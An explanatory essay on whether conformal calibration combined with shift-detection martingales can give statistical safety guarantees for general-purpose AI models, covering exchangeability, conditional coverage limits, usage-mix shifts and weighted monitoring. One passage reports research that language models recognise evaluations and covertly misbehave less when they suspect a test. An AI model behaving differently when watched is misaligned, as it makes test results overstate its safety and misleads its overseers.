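# Can shift detection support statistical safety guarantees for general-purpose AI models?

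## How calibration and a shift alarm are meant to work together

A statistical safety guarantee states how often an AI system may fail, for example that the chance of its next answer being unsafe is at most 1%. Engineers get this figure by testing the system on a sample of cases, and it carries over to later cases only if they resemble the sample. Often they stop resembling it. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) lists some ordinary causes: a hospital replaces an imaging scanner, a camera lens degrades, or the questions that users ask a language model change over time.

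Statisticians call a change in the distribution of the data a shift. In a common defence against shift, engineers first use sample data to set a safety threshold, such as the score at which a filter blocks an answer. They then run a statistical test on the incoming data and rely on the threshold until the test reports a change. This approach can be called calibrate-then-monitor. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) gives an early version, in which an alarm from the test signals that a deployed predictor should be retrained.

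The scheme was developed for narrow predictors with one job. General-purpose models answer questions on any subject and increasingly act through software tools, and it is far from obvious that the scheme carries over to them. To see where it could fail, one has to know what calibration and the shift alarm each provide, and the assumption they both rely on.

### Exchangeability and the calibrated threshold

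A sequence of data points is exchangeable if shuffling it leaves its joint probability distribution unchanged, so every ordering of the same values is equally likely. Cards dealt from a well-shuffled deck are exchangeable because every order is equally likely, but they are not independent, since an ace on the first deal makes an ace on the second less likely. Independent draws from a single distribution are also exchangeable. A series that drifts upward is not, because its later values tend to be higher and shuffling would destroy that pattern.

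Conformal prediction uses this property to attach a known error rate to any predictor, good or bad. Instead of one answer it returns a set of answers, built so that the set contains the right one with a chosen probability. The simplest variant is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out in four steps:

1. Divide the labelled data into two parts. Use the first part to fit the predictor and to fix a score, a number that is large when an answer fits badly with what the predictor learned. If the predictor estimates a quantity, the score can be the distance between the estimate and the true value.
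2. Compute the score of each of the n cases in the second part. These are the calibration data, and the distribution they come from is the calibration distribution.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Here α is the error rate the user will tolerate. The score in that position is the threshold.
4. For a new case, return every answer whose score does not exceed the threshold.

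If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, the set contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. The reason can be shown with 99 calibration cases and α = 10%, where the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Adding the new case makes 100 scores, and under exchangeability the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, barring ties. It falls at or below the threshold exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) also gives the matching upper limit for n calibration cases, 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), or 91% in this example, so the method is not much more cautious than it needs to be.

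The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the predictor. A bad predictor produces large scores, which raise the threshold and lead to large, unhelpful sets, but the error rate still holds. Sample size matters when α is small. With α = 1%, the rule uses the score at position 0.99(n + 1). With fewer than 99 calibration cases, no such position exists, so the only valid set is the one that contains every possible answer. The guaranteed probability is an average over possible calibration samples and new cases, so it does not apply to each kind of case separately.

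Safety claims usually concern losses, such as an unsafe output reaching a user, rather than answer sets. The expected loss is called the risk, and conformal risk control extends the same reasoning to it. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026), the method needs a parameter, λ, such that raising λ never increases the loss in any case. The user picks the lowest λ at which the average loss on the calibration data, after a cautious adjustment for the case not yet seen, is at most α. The expected loss on the next case is then also at most α. Conformal prediction is the special case in which λ sets the size of the answer set and the loss is 1 if the set misses the right answer and 0 otherwise. Another suitable loss is the share of correct labels that a classifier leaves out of its list, since adding labels can never increase that share.

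Suppose a chatbot has an output filter with adjustable strictness, and the loss is 1 whenever an unsafe answer gets through. A developer has 999 test conversations and wants a risk of at most 1%. The cautious adjustment is to count the unseen conversation as a failure, so (failures + 1)/1000 must be no more than 0.01. The right setting is therefore the loosest one that lets through at most nine unsafe answers in the test conversations.

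The requirement on the dial excludes some natural losses. For example, if the loss is the share of false statements among those a medical chatbot keeps in its answer, stricter filtering can remove a true statement and raise that share. Prinster and colleagues extended the guarantee to losses of this type by making assumptions about how smoothly the loss varies and how stable the calibration procedure is. Their extension does not relax the standard method's basic condition that the next case must be exchangeable with the calibration cases.

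### The alarm

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that any shift test designed for a fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if it is repeated on an endless stream of data, even when nothing has changed. A test with a 5% error rate, run afresh each day, produces about 18 false alarms a year and has about a 1% chance of getting through the first 90 days without one. Operators soon learn to ignore an alarm like that. Long-running monitors therefore need a bound on the chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the system.

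One way to get such a bound starts from conformal p-values. When a new data point arrives, the monitor computes a score for it. The point's p-value is the fraction of all scores so far, including its own, that are at least as large as its own. A p-value of 0.02 means the point is stranger than about 98% of what came before. If the data are exchangeable and the monitor breaks ties at random, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

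The p-values are also independent of one another, even though each calculation reuses the same old data. As Angelopoulos and colleagues explain, tomorrow's p-value depends on which values have appeared up to today but not on their order, whereas today's p-value depends only on the order. Under exchangeability, every order is equally likely, so today's p-value gives no information about tomorrow's. This independence holds only if the monitor adds each point to the comparison pool after scoring it. A monitor that compares every new point with the same fixed sample gets dependent p-values and needs a different construction. Liu and colleagues use one, and *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) derives another.

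The next step is to combine the stream of p-values into a single running measure of evidence, and the standard way to do this is a betting game. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against the null hypothesis that nothing has changed. The gambler chooses a bet before each new p-value p appears, and the money is then multiplied by a factor that averages exactly 1 if p is uniform. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025), a paper on monitoring deployed AI systems, uses the factor 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is −1, 0 or 1. Choosing ε = −1 is a bet on small p-values, so a p-value of 0.02 multiplies the money by 1.48 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6.

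While the null hypothesis is true, no betting strategy can make the money grow on average. A process with that property that starts at 1 and never falls below zero is a test martingale. After a shift, strange points keep arriving and the p-values bunch together, so a gambler who has noticed can multiply the money repeatedly. If the p-values settled at 0.1, each bet would return 1.4 times the stake, and one unit would grow past 100 after 14 observations. If they settled at 0.4, a much milder anomaly, it would take 49 observations.

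The alarm sounds when the money reaches a preset level. Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, gives the bound that makes this useful. If M_t is the gambler's money at time t, starting from 1, then under the null hypothesis

P(M_t ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α.

If the alarm is set to go off at 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm, over an unlimited run, is at most 1%. The same limit applies to a gambler who starts with one unit and makes only fair bets. If the gambler had more than a 1% chance of reaching 100 units, they could plan to stop there and would expect to leave with more than one unit, which fair bets do not allow.

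Some monitors provide a weaker form of false-alarm control that bounds the average run length, which is the expected time until the first false alarm. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) explains that a monitor with a finite average run length is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, and may have a substantial probability of raising one early if its other runs last long enough. *WATCH* used an average run length of 20,000 in one set of experiments, which would allow around fifty false alarms a day in a service that handles a million requests daily. Only the bound from Ville's inequality can support a claim about never raising a false alarm.

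### What silence is worth

Calibration guarantees that the risk on the next case is at most α if the calibration data and that case are exchangeable. The shift alarm guarantees that the chance of ever seeing an alarm is at most 1% if the whole stream is exchangeable. The operator wants a different guarantee, that the risk is at most α as long as the alarm is silent.

Calibration and the alarm's 1% bound on false alarms both assume that no shift has occurred. After a shift, calibration no longer limits failures. Ville's inequality limits only false alarms when nothing has changed, so it does not ensure that a shift will trigger an alarm. An alarm that never sounds would satisfy the 1% bound. Neither guarantee covers the period between a harmful shift, meaning one that raises the risk above the tolerated level, and the alarm that reveals it, which is when people need protection.

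Closing the gap requires a bound on detection power, the probability that the monitor catches a harmful shift within a given time. Two monitors with the same false-alarm rate can have very different detection power. For example, an operator might believe there is a 10% chance that a harmful shift occurred this month. If the monitor had a 90% probability of catching such a shift and raised no alarm, the chance that one occurred falls to about 1%, but if that probability was only 1%, the chance stays at about 10%.

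How soon the alarm fires matters as well as how likely it is to fire. Suppose the risk of failure jumps from 1% to 5% in a system that handles 10,000 cases a day. The system will have failed about 25 times if the alarm fires after 500 cases, and about 3,500 times if it takes a week.

Running a monitor for longer does not guarantee that it will catch a real shift. Kuang and Xia proved this for monitors whose false-alarm bound holds whatever the underlying distribution, which is the main attraction of conformal methods, when the data shift as soon as monitoring begins. In that setting, the size of the calibration sample limits the chance of ever detecting the shift. An endless stream of new data reveals the new distribution in full but adds no information about the old one, and with too few data points from the old distribution, nobody can tell whether the two differ.

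For normally distributed scores whose mean moves by μ standard deviations, the ceiling is

Φ(√n·|μ| − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Put in a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation and a 1% false-alarm bound. With 100 calibration points, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most about 9%. With 1,000 points the ceiling is about 80%, and with 10,000 it is practically 100%. A tenth of a standard deviation sounds negligible, but if the failures sit in a rare corner of the data, a dangerous shift can look about that small in the average score.

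The same paper contains the result most favorable to the scheme. Once someone specifies the smallest effect on the monitored score that matters, Kuang and Xia can guarantee detection with any chosen probability below 100%, given a large enough calibration sample. The required sample and the waiting time both grow roughly with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as much of each. This gives a lower bound on the alarm's power, but only for shifts that move the monitored score by at least the specified amount.

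Experiments on narrow predictors are also encouraging. In tests by Vovk and colleagues on wine-quality data, the martingales rose to around 10⁷⁰ after a change, and they grew fastest for the predictor whose accuracy the change reduced most. This is good evidence that alarms can track harm, but it covers only the shifts the researchers tried, and a safety claim has to cover other shifts too.

### A sepsis predictor and a chatbot

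The scheme looks reasonable in an example from the *WATCH* paper. A hospital uses a model to predict a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection, from vital signs, laboratory tests, medical history and demographics. An increase in young adult patients should be harmless, because the training data contain plenty of them and their risk is low and easy to predict. A shift to a much older population than the one in the training data would be dangerous, as would a new microbial strain that is especially severe in children.

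This setting suits calibrate-then-monitor in many ways. The population is the hospital's own patients, and past records provide a sample of it. The loss is clear, and the correct label for a patient is usually known within days, so the monitor can use real errors. Patients do not study the model and change their symptoms to suit it. Detection can also be quick. In the *WATCH* experiments, martingales with a threshold of 100, which corresponds to a false-alarm level of 1%, took on average between about 115 and 192 observations to flag a harmful change in three tabular datasets, none of them about sepsis. However, a warning that leads a doctor to give antibiotics early may prevent the outcome that would have counted as the correct label. A careful hospital could still state the assumptions, check most of them and accept the rest.

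Prinster and colleagues leave the extension of *WATCH* to foundation models and AI agents as future work. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) shows most clearly why this extension is hard. It treats a deployed language model as one long process in which each step consists of a prompt P_t, a response R_t, and feedback U_t from the user, a tool or the environment. Each prompt and response may depend on everything that came before it, and the distribution of responses can also change with the retrieval system, the decoding settings or a new version of the model.

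In a process like this, the order of events carries information, which exchangeability rules out. A user who gets a poor answer rephrases the question. Someone who finds a prompt that gets past a filter reuses and shares it. After an agent deletes a file, it works in a directory without that file. Shuffling these steps often produces a history that could not have occurred. Xie's own list of causes includes users who adapt to earlier responses, retrieval sources that change, tools that create feedback loops, and model updates.

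Xie proposes reducing each interaction to a score for one property of interest, such as reliability or safety, learning how that score behaves in a reference period, and sounding an alarm when it departs from that behaviour permanently. An alarm could trigger recalibration, human review or the suspension of a feature, and the old calibration guarantees may need to be withdrawn and rebuilt. The proposal is sensible, but the paper is a discussion piece and contains no theorem or experiment showing that this approach delivers a safety bound. If today's prompt depends on yesterday's answer, today's score generally does too, so reducing a conversation to one number does not remove the dependence.

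### Five conditions

For the calibrated risk bound to hold up between one alarm and the next, five things have to be true at once.

1. There must be a defined population, from which both the calibration data and the future cases come. "Patients admitted to this hospital" is one. "Whatever people will ask the model next year" names no distribution that anyone can sample today. Even narrow tools run into this: Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, remark that an AI scribe newly installed in a hospital has, by definition, little data from before any change.

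2. The monitor needs a suitable null hypothesis, one that is true while the system is safe and false when it is not. Exchangeability is often too strict for this, since the arrival of younger patients violates it without hurting anyone (*WATCH* adapts to mild shifts of that kind instead of sounding an alarm). Dependence in the data can violate it too. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, simulated a forecasting system in which the underlying process never changed. When successive scores used fresh data, the martingale crossed its alarm level in 2 or 3 of 60 runs, in line with Ville's inequality at the 5% level they had set. When successive 96-step forecasts shared 95 of their 96 target values, as they do in practice, it crossed in 58 or 59 of 60.

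3. The monitored signal has to respond to harm. Labels usually arrive late or never, so many monitors watch a stand-in such as the model's confidence, and Zhou and colleagues warn that a badly chosen measure may have little or no power to detect the shift that actually comes. In simulations by Kuang and Xia, three monitors built to notice scores moving up or down almost never detected changes that altered the spread or shape of the scores symmetrically around the middle, while a monitor built to look at the tails detected nearly all of them. Some methods track the risk itself, as *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) does for a language model that answers questions, but they need at least some true labels.

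4. Detection must be fast enough for the harm in question. A delay of a few hundred cases may be tolerable for a wrong film recommendation and intolerable for an agent with access to a bank account. The delay also depends on the design of the monitor: Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that with standard conformal martingales it can grow in proportion to the time the system ran normally before the change.

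5. The change must not depend on the system itself. Both halves of the scheme picture a world that moves on its own while the system looks on. A system that learns from its errors, or whose answers shape the next questions, helps to write the data that its monitor reads. In the experiments of Han and colleagues, a forecaster that kept updating itself absorbed a lasting change within one 96-step forecast horizon, so that its own errors soon looked normal again, while the errors of the original, frozen model stayed high and still carried the signal.

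## Which population the calibrated probability describes

A claim that a model fails at most 2% of the time applies to a particular population of inputs. For the sepsis predictor, that population is the hospital's own admissions. A chatbot that accepts almost any request has no such natural population. The 2% could refer to all of last month's conversations, to medical questions only, or to the next question from one particular person, and the same model can have a different failure rate for each.

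By default, the probability that a conformal method guarantees is an average over the calibration distribution, which statisticians call a marginal guarantee. A conditional guarantee holds for each input separately. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, illustrate the difference with a doctor who tells each patient how far a treatment will lower their blood pressure. A 95% marginal guarantee allows the doctor to be wrong about every patient under 25, provided they are no more than 5% of the clinic's patients and errors among older patients are rare enough to keep the overall rate within 5%. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives a milder example, in which an overall error rate of 5% is 10% for men and 0% for women.

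If the overall failure rate is r and a group sends a share w of the requests, the group's failure rate can be as high as r/w. For example, if the overall rate is 2%, a group that sends 10% of the requests could have a failure rate of 20%, and a group that sends 2% of them could have every request fail.

An unlucky calibration sample can also make the threshold too loose. More data from the same source would fix this, though not the problem of the under-25s. One of Vovk's bounds implies that if a threshold is calibrated for a 1% error rate on 1,000 cases, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is at most about 2.4%. With 10,000 cases, the upper limit falls to about 1.3%.

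### Why no method can cover every input

Vovk, and Lei and Wasserman in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012), proved that no useful method can extend the guarantee to every individual input without assumptions about the data. Suppose a method guarantees, for every possible distribution and almost every input, that its answer set contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. If the answer is a number and inputs never repeat exactly, the sets must have infinite expected length. If the answer comes from a fixed list, every item on the list must appear in the set with probability at least 1 − α. On a six-option question with a 90% guarantee, the set would contain at least 5.4 options on average.

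The proof compares the real population with a hypothetical one. The two are identical except in a tiny region around an input that is absent from the calibration data, where the correct answer is different. A sample of ordinary size will almost never include a point from that region, so the data look the same for both populations. Because the method's guarantee covers both, the set it returns for that input has to include both answers. The same argument applies to any other answer, so the set must contain practically every possible answer.

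Inputs that recur are an exception. If many calibration cases have exactly the same input, a method can use those cases alone and give a narrow set. Any text prompt could in principle recur, because it is a string of characters, so the theorem does not strictly rule out a guarantee for each prompt. In practice, this helps only with popular prompts. If a prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of being the next request, a calibration sample of 1,000 cases has at most a 0.1% chance of containing it. The two-worlds argument then applies almost unchanged, and each possible answer must appear in the set with probability at least 1 − α − 0.001.

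Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee is possible, one that covers every group above a certain size but not very small ones. A crude method can guarantee at most 5% errors in any group that makes up at least a tenth of the population by calibrating for 0.5% errors overall. Even if all the errors fell on one such group, its error rate would be only 5%. Their main theorem shows that no distribution-free method does essentially better than this kind of construction. The overall limit becomes very strict for safety claims. A 1% limit for every group with at least 1% of the traffic requires an overall limit of 0.01%, and split conformal prediction then needs at least 9,999 calibration cases before it can rule out any possible answer.

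The promise is so demanding because it covers every group, including groups nobody has thought of. If the groups are named in advance, a developer can use Vovk's conditional version of the method, which sorts the calibration cases into categories and computes a separate threshold for each. The error rate then holds within each category under the usual exchangeability assumption. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists this method among several partial ways around the impossibility result. Each category needs its own calibration data, so at a 1% error rate a developer with 50 categories needs at least 99 labelled cases in each.

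### The same model with a different mix of tasks

An average over tasks can change when no task does. Take an imaginary model with three kinds of use:

| Task | Failure rate | Share of use at calibration | Contribution to risk | Share of use later | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1% | 60% | 0.6 points | 30% | 0.3 points |
| Medical questions | 5% | 10% | 0.5 points | 40% | 2.0 points |
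| Everything else | 3% | 30% | 0.9 points | 30% | 0.9 points |
| All use | | 100% | **2.0%** | 100% | **3.2%** |

The developer's claim of "at most 2%" was true at calibration but later became false, even though the model got no worse at anything. People asking medical questions faced a 5% failure rate all along, which the developer's figure did not show.

Separate claims for each task would have remained true after the change. The highest of the three rates, 5%, is also an upper limit for any mix of these tasks. That limit is two and a half times the figure the developer would like to advertise, and it holds only if the rate within each task stays the same. "Medical questions" is itself a mixture, and a shift from questions about colds to questions about drug doses could raise its 5% rate.

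Real shares of use do move this much, though usually more slowly. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a large random sample of consumer messages and found that the share unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. Most of the change came from existing users doing different things, not from new users joining, even though the number of messages grew almost sixfold. A claim limited to a fixed group of customers would therefore still have covered a changing mix of tasks. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that writing fell from 36% to 24% of all messages by mid-2025, while information-seeking rose from 14% to 24%.

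Claude's usage data show faster changes. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) compared Claude.ai conversations from November 2025 and February 2026. Over those three months, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, personal use rose from 35% to 42%, and the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of the total. Some of this change came from the school calendar and some from an influx of casual users. Coding was also moving to a different Anthropic product, so part of the population had left Claude.ai.

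The population of conversations changes even within a week. In data that Anthropic (2026) published in June, personal use made up around 35% of chat conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, when people also asked more medical questions. A developer who calibrates only on a Tuesday's conversations therefore has no sample of weekend use. Use also changes over the year. Tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

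These figures are shares of use without failure rates, so they cannot show that risk went up, but they do indicate how large the effect could be. If seven percentage points of use move from a task that fails 1% of the time to one that fails 5% of the time, the overall risk rises by 0.28 points. If twenty points move, it rises by 0.8. For a claimed risk of 2%, the first increase is minor but the second is serious. The broad categories in these studies may also hide larger shifts among the rare requests where the worst failures are likely to be.

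A task's failure rate also depends on who is using the model. In *Learning curves*, people who had used Claude for at least six months had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users, and the gap was still about 3 points between people doing the same narrowly defined task. Claude judged which conversations were successful, and satisfied users are more likely to stay, so the data do not prove that people improve with practice. The cause matters little for calibration, because either way an influx of beginners can change a task's failure rate even if the task's share of use stays the same. Such influxes are common. For example, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) describes growth across age groups and countries in a single quarter.

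### Test prompts and real prompts

Developers often calibrate on benchmarks and conversations written by testers before a product has any users. One can check whether this data comes from the same population as real requests by trying to tell the two apart. If it did, nobody could do better than chance.

Language models distinguish tests from real use much better than chance. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues assembled 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked models which came from evaluations and which from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that given one test transcript and one real one, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and human judges scored 0.92. Both models and humans were better at spotting tests when the transcript showed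 an agent at work.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that models behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's reasoning models often remarked in their reasoning that they were probably in an alignment test, and the researchers' interventions showed that this awareness made covert misbehaviour less frequent and its absence made it more frequent. A failure rate from such a test therefore describes a model that suspects it is being tested, and is likely to underestimate the failure rate in deployment.

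This is harder to repair than a change in the mix of tasks. A developer who knows each task's new share can recompute the average, but if every calibration case looks like a test, there are no cases from the other population to weight more heavily. It is better to calibrate on a random sample of real conversations and have people grade the answers the model gave. This can be done only after release, and mostly by the company that holds the logs. Outside researchers can use public collections of chats, but Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) notes that these lean towards casual use.

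### What reweighting assumes

When the calibration data contain the right kinds of cases in the wrong proportions, weighting the cases can correct the proportions. In the example with three tasks, medical questions went from 10% to 40% of use, so each medical case in the calibration data should count four times. Coding went from 60% to 30%, so each coding case should count half. The weighted average of the old failures is then 3.2%, which is the correct new risk, and the developer can calculate it without labelling any new conversations.

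Weighted conformal prediction applies this idea to the threshold. It weights each input by its density ratio, which is how common the input is in the new population divided by how common it was in the old one. If the weights are right and the relation between inputs and correct answers has not changed, the guarantee carries over exactly. This is difficult for prompts because almost every prompt is unique, and nobody can estimate how common it is.

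Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, get round this by measuring similarity of meaning. Their method has four steps:

1. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of 384 numbers, such that prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. A classifier learns to tell the calibration prompts from a batch of new, unlabelled prompts.
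3. Calibration prompts that the classifier takes for new ones get large weights, and the rest get small weights.
4. The weighted calibration scores, together with a cautious allowance for the case not yet seen, give one threshold for the whole batch.

The method was tested on multiple-choice questions by calibrating on one subject and testing on another, across 272 ordered pairs of subjects. The tests used 16 open models and a coverage target of 90%. Standard conformal prediction fell well below the target on some pairs for every model, and for several models it missed the target on more than half the pairs. Reweighting raised median coverage for every model, while the answer sets grew only modestly. It helped most on the pairs where the standard method had failed worst, so it was doing more than enlarging every set.

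It does not restore the original guarantee, however. Lin and colleagues prove that the right answer is in the set with probability at least

1 − α − Σᵢ E[πᵢ · TVᵢ],

where πᵢ is the normalised weight of calibration case i. TVᵢ measures how far the joint distribution of the scores changes if case i and the new case trade places, and under exchangeability it is zero. Otherwise its size depends on the scores of new cases, which nobody can compute without the correct answers. To show that the loss is small, Lin and colleagues assume that the distribution of scores changes gradually from one meaning to the next, so that prompts with nearby embeddings have similar chances of failure.

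That assumption is plausible for school subjects but doubtful for safety. A chemistry student and a poisoner may ask about the same compound in nearly the same words, and a few odd characters that switch off a model's refusals might barely change the embedding. Attackers will look for small changes in meaning that bring large changes in risk. The weights are also estimates, and such estimates can be badly wrong for safety classifiers.

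Reweighting also reduces the effective amount of data. Lin and colleagues measure this with the effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², where wᵢ is the weight of case i. With 1,000 calibration cases in the original proportions, the weights for the three tasks leave an effective sample of about 490. If medical questions had been 1% of the calibration data and then rose to 40% of use, each of the ten medical cases would have a weight of 40, and the effective sample would be around 60. Reweighting cannot correct for a task absent from the calibration data.

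The method also needs a batch of prompts from the new population, so someone has to notice the change and collect a sample before recalibrating. Until then, the operator is relying on a calibrated probability that may not hold for the new population.

### How little past behaviour settles

Samples from the new population might be unnecessary if we understood the model well enough to predict what it will do there. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how far such prediction can go under generous assumptions. Their observer knows, for one environment, the exact probability of every outcome after each decision the agent could make. In that environment, the agent's own beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct. The agent always chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its internal model of the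 world. The observer can see the utility of each outcome, so only the internal model is hidden.

Bellot and colleagues prove that if the environment then changes, and the agent and the observer know only that some part of it now works differently, the observer cannot rule out any decision in any situation. When utilities range from 0 to 1, the agent's preference for one decision over another could be as low as −1, the lowest possible value, just as if the observer had never seen the agent act.

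Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. The AI has learned the true effects of both treatments, but must now treat patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that the AI could have. Both fit everything the observer has seen, but they imply different best treatments for the new patients. Even perfect data on the old patients would not let the observer determine which model the AI has.

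The reasoning resembles the two-worlds argument about unseen inputs and has a similar limit. Some possible internal model would lead to a bad decision, but this is no evidence that the AI has that model. Real systems are not arbitrary, and their behaviour often carries over to new settings. The theorem rules out only a guarantee that is derived from behaviour alone and holds for every possible change.

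Knowing more about the change restores some predictability. An observer who knows exactly which variable has been fixed, and at what value, can rule out some decisions, most easily if that value was already common in the old environment. Observations from several environments narrow the range further, and so does a sample of the new inputs. Even then, the gains can be modest. In one version of the example, the observer knows that the share of patients with high blood pressure rises from 40% to 90%, but the bounds do not rule out either treatment.

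### An open world or a named group

The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich concludes from difficulties like these that safety in an open world cannot be proved. Traditional safety engineering starts from the failure rates of known components, such as brakes or landing gear. A system that perceives its surroundings must also detect when something is unfamiliar, so that it can act cautiously. This requires an internal representation in which unfamiliar things differ from familiar ones. Dietterich argues that nobody can guarantee this for things that nobody has yet encountered, and that a proof of safety would need that guarantee.

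This objection seems right for a claim about every possible use, and the theorems of Vovk and of Bellot and colleagues support it. The usual reply is that engineers seldom make such claims. A developer could instead say, "Between January and March, among nurses at these four hospitals using version 3 of this product, at most 2% of answers about drug doses contain a dangerous error." This claim specifies a user group, a product and a period, so it covers a definite set of conversations whose failures one could count.

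Random sampling can largely support a claim of this form. Suppose the hospitals pick 1,000 of the quarter's conversations at random and pharmacists grade them. Every conversation had the same chance of selection, so the graded and ungraded ones are exchangeable by design, however much the nurses' questions drifted between January and March. If 20 of the 1,000 contain a dangerous error, the rate for the whole quarter is very likely within about one percentage point of 2%. But the hospitals don't have this figure until April. To rely on it for the next quarter, they have to assume that the next quarter will resemble the last, which is the original problem on a smaller scale.

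In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out that the same humanoid robot poses different risks in a care home and in a factory, and that traditional safety practice assesses it separately in each, within stated operating conditions. They also explain that certifying a part is harder when engineers don't know how it will be used. An electric motor for cars might drive one wheel or a whole axle, and analysing all the possible arrangements is harder than analysing one real car. A general-purpose model can be used in far more ways than a motor.

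For such models, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given context. A safety case must state its scope, including who has access, which safeguards are in place and how long the argument remains valid. But Buhl, Sett and colleagues expect that the context will often be a wide release, in which many users can ask for anything. "Anyone with a free account" is a named user group in a legal sense, but it doesn't specify what those people will ask. The reply to Dietterich therefore works for the nurses but only weakly for the public chatbot. The chatbot's developer can report last quarter's failure rate but has little basis for promising next quarter's.

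The period may be the hardest of the three limits to set. In an illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues allow for a year of expected improvements in prompting and in the software around the model, after which the developer must prepare a new case. That allowance covers changes in what the model can do, but the mix of requests can change much sooner, as it did on Claude.ai between one November and the following February.

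## What the alarm treats as normal

The mix of requests to a public chatbot changes constantly. A conformal martingale tests whether the data stream is exchangeable, so for such a service its null hypothesis is false from the first week. Ville's inequality limits the chance of an alarm only when the stream is exchangeable, so that limit does not apply to the chatbot.

Ordinary variation in use can set off such an alarm quickly. Personal use of Claude rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to almost 50% at weekends. A gambler who knew this and started betting on Saturday morning that the weekend rate applied would typically have 100 times the original stake after about 110 conversations. If personal use rose only from 35% to 36%, this would take about 21,000 conversations, which a service with a million conversations a day handles in half an hour. A real monitor would need longer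 because it has to learn the new rate as it goes, but on a busy service the wait would still be short.

These alarms would be correct in the statistical sense, because use really has changed, but the operator could not learn anything about harm from them. The absence of alarms would also be hard to interpret. If the data are always shifting, a monitor that raises no alarm for a month either had too little power to detect the shift or was measuring something that happened not to change. Shuffling each week's conversations before scoring them would remove most of the weekly cycle but not a trend, and it would add a delay of up to a week.

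Even a monitor that looks at the model's errors can fail to distinguish harmful shifts from mostly harmless ones. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) tested such a monitor on a simulated classifier with two classes. They gave a conformal martingale the true labels and a score that reflected how badly the classifier did, then raised the share of one class by five percentage points every 75 cases. The classifier's error rate rose substantially when the share went from 50% to 85%, but did not rise much above its original level when the share went from 10% to 45%. Over 50 runs of each setting, the martingales behaved much the same in both. They consistently detected only a much sharper drift, from 10% to 90% in steps of 20 percentage points.

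In another test, the data had already shifted before monitoring began. The martingales did not grow, because a stream that is equally bad throughout is exchangeable and gives them nothing to detect. Such a monitor compares new data with earlier data, but a safety claim needs a comparison with a fixed standard. Podkopaev and Ramdas prefer to test the risk directly, which requires true labels. Other researchers still test for change but redefine what counts as no change.

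### Following mild shifts with weights

WATCH, the method of Prinster and colleagues, has a null hypothesis that leaves room for mild changes in the inputs. It uses the same density ratios as weighted conformal prediction, but puts them into the alarm's p-value as well as the calibrated threshold. If v is the score of the new case and vᵢ are the scores in the comparison pool, which includes the new case, the weighted p-value is

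p = Σᵢ wᵢ · (1{vᵢ > v} + u · 1{vᵢ = v}).

Each 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The number u is drawn at random between 0 and 1 to break ties, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Equal weights give the ordinary conformal p-value. In WATCH, each weight is proportional to the estimated density ratio of that case's input.

Suppose a hospital has calibration data on 19 old patients and 80 young ones, and another old patient arrives, bringing the pool to 20 old and 80 young. If four of the old calibration patients have higher scores than the new patient and nobody else does, the ordinary p-value is between 0.04 and 0.05, which looks like evidence of a shift. But suppose old patients have gone from 20% to 60% of admissions. Each old patient in the pool should then have a weight of 3 and each young patient a weight of 0.5. The p-value rises to between 0.12 and 0.15,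 which is much less surprising.

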